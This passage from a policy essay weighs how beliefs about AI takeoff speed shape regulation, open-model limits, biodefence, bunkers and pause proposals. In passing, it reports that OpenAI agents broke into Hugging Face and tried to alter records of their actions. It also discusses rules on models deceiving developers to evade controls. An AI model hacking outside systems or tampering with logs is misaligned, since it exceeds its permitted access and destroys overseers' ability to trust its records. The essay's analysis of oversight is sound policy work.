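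All three laws cover models that a company uses only internally, but less thoroughly than models it releases. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to explain in a public framework how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. They have to publish a report on a particular model only when they make that model available to others. Late amendments removed assessments of internal models from public disclosure, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

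*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies several weaknesses in the California and New York laws. Companies must review risks before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines that word. Companies also decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to disclose, and a model can improve a little every day without any one change seeming important. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results, so they cannot independently check the summaries.

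*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use of AI models. Kwon and Casper think the Act would cover most models used internally, but would require detailed reports only on models that companies put on the market.

The state laws also miss many of the small failures that Narayanan hopes people will learn from. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to evade controls can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to alter records of their actions, which might qualify. But a company could argue that its hacking test was designed to provoke that behaviour, and a similar escape without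 deception might not count.

The laws differ more in how they check companies:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

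Only Illinois requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether a company complies with the law's safety framework rules and, according to DLA Piper (2026), examines its internal controls. A company whose framework never measured how much of its research AI does could therefore pass the audit without revealing that share. The audits may also start too late if the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027.

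New York's original act also included an annual audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), omits the audit but lets a new state office add reporting requirements. The office could therefore ask for many of the missing indicators without waiting another 21 months for a new law.

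Fines may do little to enforce these rules. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing and infrastructure every 15 minutes.

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments that companies signed in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those terms alone don't settle whether the auditors will examine models used only inside a company, or whether anyone will collect the indicators in the table.

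### Measurement and the power to stop

People with opposite views of takeoff speed can support the same measurements because each side expects the results to prove it right. When Cotra described detailed reporting on how AI companies use their own systems, Narayanan strongly supported it, even though it would reduce companies' freedom. Narayanan asked why anyone would argue for stronger restrictions if governments couldn't achieve something this mild.

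Outside measurement matters to both sides because companies have reasons to interpret their own results favourably. METR, for example, criticised Anthropic's February risk report and then expected the company to revise the public version along the lines described in METR's updated review.

Protecting whistleblowers serves the same purpose, since an employee may know that a reassuring report is wrong. But California's special protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. A researcher without that responsibility who noticed that AI was making the important decisions might have to rely on more general laws.

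The agreement doesn't extend to letting governments use the measurements to block models. A licensing system would let an agency refuse permission to develop a model, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block some models. New York's registration rule bars a large developer from operating in the state unless it files a statement, but it doesn't make approval depend on safety. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

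Chan and colleagues are open to making further development conditional on safety, but acknowledge that a government could abuse this power by slowing every company except one it favoured. This concern is close to Narayanan's worry about concentrated power. But Chan and colleagues also fear that an intelligence explosion would destroy checks on power, so they see a similar danger in leaving companies alone.

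A law could reduce the disagreement by giving an agency a power now that it could use only after a measurement crossed a stated threshold. This would partly meet Narayanan's demand for an observable warning and avoid the delay of passing a new law. But someone would have to choose the threshold, and although Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some measures of automated research, neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

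### The dispute over open models

Open-weight models make it harder to wait for evidence of harm, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A government can order a company to switch off its service, but it can't switch off thousands of private copies.

Narayanan thinks governments should not restrict open models now to prevent dangers that might appear later. He thinks a government would first need evidence that advice from AI was what attackers lacked, and that limiting open models would work better or cost less than other defences. Cotra finds the question confusing. Open models let outsiders see what AI can do and carry out safety research without a company's permission, but she worries that a frightening test result in 2027 could make people wish they had created a way to restrict such models in 2025.

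The smallpox example shows a problem with Narayanan's position. Narayanan would consider a pause only if open models were well behind the best closed ones, because otherwise attackers would already have the capability. But the size of that gap may depend on the restrictions that Narayanan opposes. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models are about four months behind. If a closed model revealed a new danger, people might have only four months before an open model posed the same danger, less than a fifth of the time New York needed for its law.

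This doesn't show that early limits would work. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, and an American limit wouldn't stop them from publishing more. Without China's cooperation, the United States could give up much of the benefit of its own open models, and attackers could still have models nearly as good when the bad test result came.

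## Defence, shelters and bunkers

Even if governments can't recall a dangerous model once people have copied it, people can still make themselves harder to hurt. Whether that effort looks worthwhile depends heavily on takeoff speed.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, where one AI is far ahead of everyone else, drones kill the few people who survive the biological attack, including some in bunkers. The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody gives two more reasons why hiding would fail. People in a bunker normally wait for the danger to pass, but an AI that had taken over would leave them no world to return to. They would also depend on stored supplies, spare parts and repair workers from outside. Neither reason depends on the essay's claim that a superintelligence would find everyone, which it makes with far too much certainty.

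Someone who expects several years of partial disruption has different disasters in mind, such as a long blackout after a cyberattack or an epidemic that a few people engineered with AI's help. These disasters are temporary, and most of the world survives them.

Speed also determines how much protection people can install in time. Suppose fitting air filters in every building takes five years at a steady pace, and the work starts when AGI arrives. A three-month takeoff would end with 5% of buildings done, a two-year takeoff would end with 40% done, and a ten-year takeoff would leave five years to spare.

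### Buterin's programme

Buterin prefers defences that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") to those that track down every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves"). Tracking down every attacker would require one power to watch everyone, and a strong AI could take over that surveillance system and use it to attack. He accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead.

He would combat disease with ventilation, filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light and two kinds of testing. One would let people learn within hours that they were infected. The other would screen the environment for new pathogens, which standard PCR tests can't do because they copy only genetic sequences that the tester already knows to look for.

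To defend against hacking, he would supplement AI's search for flaws with formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets its specification. He expects flaws to remain mainly in less important software and in programs whose purpose is too complicated to specify exactly. Computer chips would need similar checks. Part of his evidence, a falling trend in bug rates, is weak because it comes from an AI-generated survey. The argument also applies better to new code than to the old control systems that many power stations and waterworks still use.

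The AI that protects a person from manipulation by checking a persuader's arguments would run on that person's own device and work only for them. Message Checker, an app in Taiwan, already scans messages on the user's phone for rumours and scams. Giving everyone such a system would take a long time, so Buterin suggests that protecting politicians, civil servants and some programmers might be enough at first. For physical security, he wants local authorities to use locally developed, open-source technology, so that they don't all rely on one company. This would protect them less if most of the local systems were built on the same few AI models, because one flaw could then disable many of the systems.

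### Whether the measures would stop an epidemic

Buterin estimates that the measures against disease could together cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20. He suggests a factor of 4 from cleaner air, 3 from infected people learning immediately that they should isolate, and 1.5 from stronger immune defences, which multiply to 18. He concludes that no existing airborne disease, not even measles, could keep spreading.

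We can check this using the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. The usual range for measles is 12 to 18. Dividing that by 18 gives 0.7 to 1, so measles would die out or be at the threshold for spreading. Dividing by 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8, so it would keep spreading. The claim about measles therefore holds only near the top of his range.

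The figure of 18 also assumes that everyone adopts every measure. If cleaner air covers only 40% of the places where people infect one another, transmission falls to 70% of its old level (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 4) instead of 25%. The table shows the same calculation for all three measures.

| Share covered by each measure | Cut in transmission | New infections per case, if R0 is 3 | New infections per case, if R0 is 15 |
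|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 times | 2.7 | 13.7 |
| 40% | 2.2 times | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 11 times | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 18 times | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Partial coverage still helps a lot. With an R0 of 3, one case leads to about 59,000 new infections in the tenth round of transmission. At 40% coverage, it leads to about 18. The disease would still spread, but far more slowly, giving vaccine makers much longer to respond.

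The factors multiply only if each measure works equally well on the transmission that the others leave. In practice the measures may overlap, because someone who isolates at home can still infect their family, and homes may be the last buildings to get good filters.

An attacker could also infect many people directly. If each case led to 0.83 others, each person infected in the original attack would still account for about six cases, including their own. Buterin adds that these measures don't deal with insect-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). RAND (2025) studied physical defences against extreme biological threats and warned that its work was "not precise or conclusive".

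### What people have built

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told new researchers, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." Karen Hao reports the remark in her book *Empire of AI*, and her source was a researcher who was there, according to an excerpt on Slashdot. NDTV reports that Sutskever also mentioned the bunker on other occasions.

Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) report in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* that Sutskever thought governments would want the technology so badly that the scientists behind it would need protection. The bunker was therefore meant to protect them from other people, and he said that using it would be optional. Neither he nor OpenAI had responded to the reporters when the article appeared, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone started building it.

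The evidence about Anthropic is thinner. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that some employees were looking at remote properties as private refuges. Its headline refers to tech workers who "buy bunkers", but the article describes no purchases. The Azerbaijani site Vesti.az, which also summarises the *Journal*'s reporting, says that employees only discussed the idea, in the company's early days. The Korea Daily also reports that foundations linked to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX discussed buying the island nation of Nauru and building shelters there, in case a disaster killed at least half of humanity. They never carried out the plan.

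Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, has an underground shelter on his estate in Hawaii, but accounts of it conflict. Harrison Dupré, in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, writes that *Wired* reported about 5,000 square feet, while Zuckerberg called it a "little shelter" and denied that it was a doomsday bunker. Ron Hubbard, who sells bunkers and says he designed this one, told Baxter, in *Apocalypse now?*, that it covers about 2,000 square feet. He put the cost at perhaps $2 million, against a rumoured $53 million, and said it is labelled a storm shelter on the plans. Stacy (2026), in *THE BUNKER CLASS*, gives a figure of $270 million for the whole estate. None of this shows that Zuckerberg built the shelter because of AI.

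Other well-known stories are also weaker than they first seem. The investor Peter Thiel applied to build a bunker-like lodge in New Zealand, but the local council refused permission in 2022. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in California he could fly to. Harrison Dupré presents this as preparation for an AI disaster, but most of the items would be just as useful in an epidemic or a war. The investor Reid Hoffman guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have a hideaway, but nobody has counted.

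*Last Line of Defense* describes a cheap shelter against disease: a plastic bubble with air pumped in through several high-grade filters in a row. The higher pressure inside makes air leak outwards, so germs can't drift in through small gaps. If each filter let through 3 particles in 10,000, two in a row would let through about 9 in 100 million. The designers are mainly concerned with mirror bacteria released by terrorists or leaked from a laboratory. A published design doesn't show that AI researchers have built such shelters at home, and the reports about Anthropic's staff mention only remote land.

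### When a bunker pays off

A bunker saves its owner only if the disaster is too severe to survive in an ordinary home, mild enough to survive in the bunker, and over before the supplies run out.

Few disasters meet all three conditions. Radiation from nuclear fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two days it is around 1% of its level after one hour. Some of Hubbard's bunkers can supply filtered air for 30 days, which is more than enough for fallout, but many people outside the blast area could do nearly as well in a basement or a large concrete building. The government specialists Fortune (2024) interviewed recommend going to the most robust building available. An epidemic can easily last longer than the 30 days of filtered air.

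The next table gives made-up probabilities for a ten-year period. The last row assumes a four-person bunker that costs $500,000, the average price Fortune reports.

| | Sudden takeoff | Intermediate takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster makes a bunker necessary | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| People inside survive the immediate danger | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| The danger ends before supplies do | 10% | 40% | 60% |
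| **The bunker saves its occupants** | **0.15%** | **3.2%** | **1.8%** |
| Cost per life saved, on average | $83 million | $3.9 million | $6.9 million |

On these numbers, the bunker is most useful in an intermediate takeoff. Disaster is more likely in a sudden takeoff, but people usually wouldn't survive it even in a bunker. In a gradual takeoff, they are less likely to need one.

American regulators often value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the bunker would seem a reasonable purchase in the last two columns. That result depends heavily on the table's assumptions. If the chance of surviving the immediate danger in an intermediate takeoff were 10% instead of 40%, the cost per life would rise to about $16 million. The table also assumes that the family reaches the bunker in time. If it did so only half the time, every cost in the last row would double. Hubbard says rich clients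 often want a bunker at each of their homes so that they can reach one in time.

### Shared refuges and household supplies

A shared refuge spreads the cost and brings together people who can grow food, treat injuries and repair equipment. RTÉ describes Fortitude Ranch in West Virginia, a 50-acre site with accommodation, bunkers, food and weapons. Baxter mentions a former missile silo in Kansas where an apartment costs $3 million.

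Sharing a refuge is a disadvantage in an epidemic. If each person who arrives has a 2% chance of being infected, the chance that at least one is infected is 8% for a family of four and 87% for a group of a hundred. A refuge could isolate new arrivals, but would need separate rooms and clean air for them. Members also have to get there, which may be hard if a cyberattack has shut down fuel supplies or transport.

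| Option | Cost | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household supplies | Low | Power or water cuts lasting a few days | Run out quickly |
| Filtered plastic shelter | Low by design | Airborne disease | Needs electricity, food and spare filters |
| Shared refuge | $2,000 to $20,000 to join Fortitude Ranch | A long breakdown in public services | Members may not reach it, or may bring disease |
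| Private bunker | About $500,000 on average | Explosions, fallout and violence | Needs maintenance, and may be in the wrong place |

Ordinary supplies are the easiest to justify, because they are cheap and useful in emergencies unrelated to AI. The British government updated its advice in October 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared*, 2026). It wants households to be able to manage on their own for three days (The National, *UK government advises stockpiling water and food*, 2026). The advice is to keep nine litres of bottled water and three days' food for each person (Williams, *Keep 9 liters of water and food at home for 3 days*, 2026).

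The advice covers emergencies in general, but it fits the attacks on critical infrastructure that Britain's cyber agency expects within two years. A family of four would need 36 litres of water for three days, or 168 litres for two weeks. The larger amount would be awkward to store in a small flat but far cheaper than a bunker. Neither amount would help much if an attack destroyed equipment that took months to replace. Household supplies also help neighbours, because they let emergency workers spend the first few days on people who can't look after themselves.

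### Whether private escape weakens prevention

Baxter argues that the more the very rich spend on private fortresses, the less reason they have to strengthen public services. Some critics quoted by Fortune similarly fear that bunkers make nuclear war look survivable. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff adds that private escape may not work, since hungry neighbours would eventually come to the door.

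This concern matters most for people who can affect the risk. Suppose the head of an AI company sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and believes that a bunker would save its occupants half the time. That executive would estimate their own risk at 5% and everyone else's at 10%. But in the sudden takeoff above, a bunker would save its occupants only 0.5% of the time, so the executive's actual risk would be 9.95%. An executive who understood this would have almost as much reason as anyone else to prevent the disaster. An executive who overestimated the bunker, or expected a slower and more survivable disaster, would have less reason to prevent it.

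There is little evidence that bunker owners behave this way. Sutskever was spending about half his time on AI safety when he talked about a bunker, so planning for a disaster doesn't have to replace trying to prevent one. The trade-off in money is clearer. The price of an average private bunker would buy 10,000 reusable respirators at $50 each, enough to help the staff of several large hospitals keep working through an epidemic.

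## How well beliefs about speed predict policy

Each of these responses, from racing to bunkers, makes more sense at some takeoff speeds than at others. In February 2026 Cotra went further, arguing that takeoff speed has always been at the heart of the disagreement over AI risk and that "this one parameter underlies a huge range of disagreements".

Her examples are whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, whether AI could wipe out humanity, and whether people should try to slow it down. She would welcome a delay of a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrives. Someone who expects AGI to barely change the pace of technology doesn't have this reason to want a delay.

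If Cotra is right, people who expect similar speeds should mostly recommend similar policies, and people whose forecasts change should change their recommendations too.

### Forecasts and recommendations

Christiano and Patel both announced new forecasts in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, having thought earlier in the year that it was at least most of a decade away. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft. An empty cell in the table means there is no clear personal recommendation to go with the forecast.

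| Person | Latest forecast | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | About a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (November 2026) | Stop improving training algorithms until companies are secure |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI that can replace a company's researchers will probably arrive in 2027 (November 2026) | Pause the whole industry, then seek an international agreement |
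| Amodei | AI may be able to build its successors without people "in the near future" (November 2026) | Slow down by law, but don't pause |
| Cotra | Superintelligence within a year, if the current acceleration compounds (November 2026) | Slow down if takeoff would otherwise be very fast (February 2026) |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps in 2027 (November 2026) | |
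| Erdil | About a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation (November 2026) | Don't pause yet; stop antagonising China |
| Buterin | Superhuman AI later than 2027 (July 2025) | Slow superintelligence down, and don't race |
| Narayanan | Gradual effects, unless something such as self-improving AI breaks the pattern (July 2026) | Gather evidence and build resilience; avoid restrictions that concentrate power |
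| Dean Ball | AGI had already arrived (December 2025, as Cotra describes a post of his) | |

Ball's cell is empty even though his online *Biography* describes him as the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, which called it imperative to win the race. A government document doesn't necessarily express its drafter's own views.

Most of the forecasts in the table are dates, while Cotra's claim is about what happens after AGI, so the table allows only a rough test of it. Cotra proposed the theory, so she should not count as evidence for it. Without her, Patel and Ball, seven people remain. The four who expect very powerful AI soon all want to slow development in some way. Of the three who expect a longer wait, only Buterin does. If forecasts were unrelated to recommendations, there would still be a one-in-seven chance that the two people who don't want a slowdown now would both be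 in the group expecting a longer wait.

That is weak support for Cotra's view. These people aren't a random sample, and Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their forecasts together. The table also counts Amodei and Lifland as agreeing, although Lifland wants the pause that Amodei rejects.

### Why Amodei and Lifland disagree

Amodei and Lifland both think AI is speeding up AI research dangerously fast. In his reply to Amodei, Lifland traces their disagreement to other beliefs. Amodei thinks that "with the right choices" people can make the risks very small. Lifland reads him as saying that a slowdown within America would probably be enough, though Amodei never quite says so. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI's help.

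Suppose two people both think the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% and want to reduce it to 1% before anyone builds superintelligence.

| Time for safety research to halve the risk | Delay needed to reach 1% | Risk after an eight-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 2 years | 8% |
| 3 years | About 13 years | 17% |

In April, CAISI measured the American lead over China at roughly eight months. Someone who believes the first row would think that slowing American companies alone could bring much of the benefit. Someone who believes the second would expect little benefit unless China slowed down as well. These two people could agree exactly on takeoff speed and still want different policies.

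They also value the benefits of AI differently, or at least Amodei gives them more space. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls surviving an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In his September essay, he describes both refusing to build AI and building it too fast as mistakes.

Another reason Amodei keeps going is that he thinks a leading company can improve the rest of the industry. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. An executive who doubted that rivals would copy good practices would have less reason to accept speeding up the field.

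### Rivalry with China

Amodei opposes a pause partly because he fears China, but the same fear leads Christiano to favour one. Christiano thinks continuing AI development without better security makes it easier for China to catch up.

Christiano argues that companies will probably need to slow down in the middle of an intelligence explosion because they can no longer control their models. If a rival had stolen the models or the methods by then, it could race ahead while they waited. He says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently gained enough access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He told Patel, "I think they should stop that right now," referring to improvements that others could quickly steal.

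Fixing the security would take months, possibly 6 to 12. Christiano forecasts that superintelligence might arrive in the same period, so companies that kept improving their models while working on security could finish the security work too late. This part of his case depends heavily on speed. If superintelligence were ten years away, companies could spend a year on security without stopping work on their models.

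Erdil and Kokotajlo agree on China more than one would expect from their forecasts. Patel reports that both want America to stop antagonising China, since a global treaty may be necessary. They also agree that the difference between 20% and more than 50% is not huge, and that people need a serious plan in either case.

### How future AI will treat people

Yet Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. They also disagree about how AI would treat people once it greatly outnumbered and outthought them, and about whether the fairly good behaviour of current models is evidence of how it would treat them.

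To see how much of a disagreement like this could come from different views of speed, suppose one person puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 50% and the chance that it would end badly at 70%, while another puts them at 20% and 10%. The chances of an explosion are roughly Kokotajlo's and Erdil's, but the chances of a bad ending are invented.

The first person's overall risk is 35% and the second's is 2%, a ratio of 17.5. Their views of speed account for a factor of 2.5 and their views of how AI would behave for a factor of 7, so speed explains about a third of the gap on a log scale. With these numbers, settling Cotra's parameter would narrow the gap but still leave the two estimates far apart.

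### Buterin's longer timeline

Buterin expects superhuman AI later than *AI 2027* did and still wants to slow it down, which seems to contradict Cotra. He writes that superintelligence would be less risky in 10 years than in 3, and less risky still in 30, because people would have more time to prepare.

But Buterin's forecast is about when superintelligence will arrive, and Cotra's claim is about what happens around that time. A long wait could still end in a fast takeoff. Buterin says defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, which is more likely if AI improves very quickly. He is therefore a counterexample to the idea that timelines determine policy, but a much weaker one to Cotra's claim about takeoff.

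Buterin differs from Amodei mainly in his distrust of concentrated power. Amodei would let democratic governments and companies set the pace together. Buterin thinks the main risk comes from people close to the military, who would push hard for exemptions from any treaty. He suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware and says such exemptions "must not be allowed", because military-only progress might raise the risk.

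Narayanan shares Buterin's distrust of concentrated power and his hope that society can defend itself, but draws a different conclusion about slowing down. That difference does fit Cotra's theory, because someone who expects AI's effects to take decades also expects to have much of the preparation time that Buterin wants a slowdown to provide. A shift in the balance between cyberattack and defence could also change Narayanan's recommendation, even if his forecast stayed the same.

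Buterin's preference for a very long wait also depends on how much weight he gives to earlier benefits. Waiting 30 years instead of 10 would mean 20 more years of deaths that superintelligence might prevent. At the current rate, those deaths would equal about 15% of the world's population.

### Studies that ask about speed and risk

A handful of famous people can't show how common these patterns are. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, is one of the more careful comparisons. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group consisted of experts in the field, while the sceptical group was mainly people with excellent forecasting records.

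| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The concerned group's median is about 170 times the sceptics' in the first row but only 1.3 times in the second. This is roughly what Cotra's theory predicts, because sceptics who thought AI was dangerous but slow would expect the harm after 2100. However, the second question also covered large falls in population and very low well-being, so the broader definition explains some of the agreement. Both questions also asked only about risk, so the forecasts don't test the link from beliefs about risk to policy.

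Weeks of discussion barely changed either group's views. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would have narrowed the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point.

Severin Field and colleagues came closer to asking about policy in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

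The researchers were split on whether regulators should set "red lines", but nearly all of them favoured measures to make companies more transparent. They agreed on transparency despite disagreeing about an intelligence explosion, as did Cotra and Narayanan. Beliefs about speed may predict support for burdensome limits much better than they predict support for gathering information.

Interviews with fewer people can cover the technical reasons in more depth, but they are weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. For *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the host invited three researchers he considered among the most insightful he knew, so their views can't be taken as representative.

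METR ran a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, on what faster AI research would lead to. It starts from the possibility that AI will match people on difficult, months-long research projects "in under a decade", which now looks cautious beside the forecasts for 2027. A pilot is mainly useful for working out how to ask the questions, and testing Cotra's claim directly would require some new questions.

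Researchers could ask people who disagree about AI policy what they would recommend if they knew takeoff would last three months, and what they would recommend if they knew it would last ten years. If people agreed with each other in both cases, speed would explain most of their dispute. If they still disagreed, the cause would be something else, such as different views about alignment or China. Narayanan said in reply to the smallpox question that strong enough evidence could justify some kind of pause, which suggests that their answers would converge somewhat.

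### When interests shape forecasts

People's policy preferences can also shape their beliefs about speed. Someone who already favours a pause may find an early date more convincing, and someone who dislikes regulation may prefer a forecast that makes it seem unnecessary. People's forecasts would then match the policies they support even if the forecasts had no influence on that support.

Companies also have financial reasons to report acceleration. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that METR's heavily redacted estimate appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned share offering at a $1.4 trillion valuation. Salvaggio describes an intelligence explosion as one of the promises behind the AI boom, so a report of acceleration could help sell the shares.

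A slowdown could benefit Anthropic too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that when Amodei called for one in September, Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company may gain from rules that keep companies in roughly the same order. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because it is about whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

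These motives make a company's statement weaker evidence without making it false. Suppose a company would announce an acceleration 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Someone who began with even odds should raise their estimate that the acceleration is real only to 60% after the announcement. If the company would announce an unreal acceleration only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 90%. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, likewise warns readers about the share sale and the redactions but still argues that a crude form of self-improvement is already under way.

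Statements that go against a person's interests or earlier position deserve more weight. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, yet he wants OpenAI to stop some of its most valuable research. He said he was speaking only for himself. Kokotajlo and Lifland want a slowdown, so early dates help their case, but they moved their forecasts later when progress fell behind *AI 2027*, and they published their comparison of the two. That counts against their choosing dates to suit their policy, though it doesn't rule out a smaller bias.

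### What the November forecasts changed

The clearest test is whether people change their recommendations when they change their forecasts. Several cases arose in November. Croxton (2026) reported the news to military readers in *‘I was seriously wrong’* two weeks after METR's report, writing that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Only the second conclusion is about takeoff speed, but people often combine the two. If someone became more worried in November, it is therefore hard to tell which belief was responsible.

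Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecast much more than their policy recommendations. In August, Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's researchers would arrive before 2029. But in that month's update, they mentioned that they had already published *AI 2040: Plan A* and their proposal for pacing American companies. In November they called a pause or substantial pacing "incredibly urgent", which changed the timing of their recommendation more than its content.

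Christiano's case supports Cotra's view better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says that Christiano describes much the same danger as he might have in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano says the risk, once hypothetical, is now severe within the next 6 to 12 months. He cites METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI produced in about a month, and he wants companies to act immediately. His worry about theft is a separate reason to act, but it would be much less pressing if he expected slow progress.

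Amodei's largest change of mind came before November. In January, he complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that some people worried about AI had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. By September he wanted to slow development himself, citing the acceleration since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The first reason is about speed, but the second is mainly about whether companies can control their models, so his change of mind supports Cotra only in part.

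In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalls spending a year and a half arguing that AI's lack of basic learning abilities made it less useful at work. His forecast moved by years, but without clear policy recommendations from before and after the change, we can't tell whether his policy views moved with it. Erdil also discussed the new evidence in November and still thought it was too early to pause.

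A forecast can be useful for policy without settling on one speed. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) describes a RAND strategy that starts from uncertainty about takeoff. Under it, the United States would now fund measures that keep its options open, such as emergency plans, tools to verify agreements and better knowledge of foreign AI systems. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a good plan must work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later.

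Whether a pause happens may depend on a fairly small number of people. Christiano thinks one would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he admits few people share his view.
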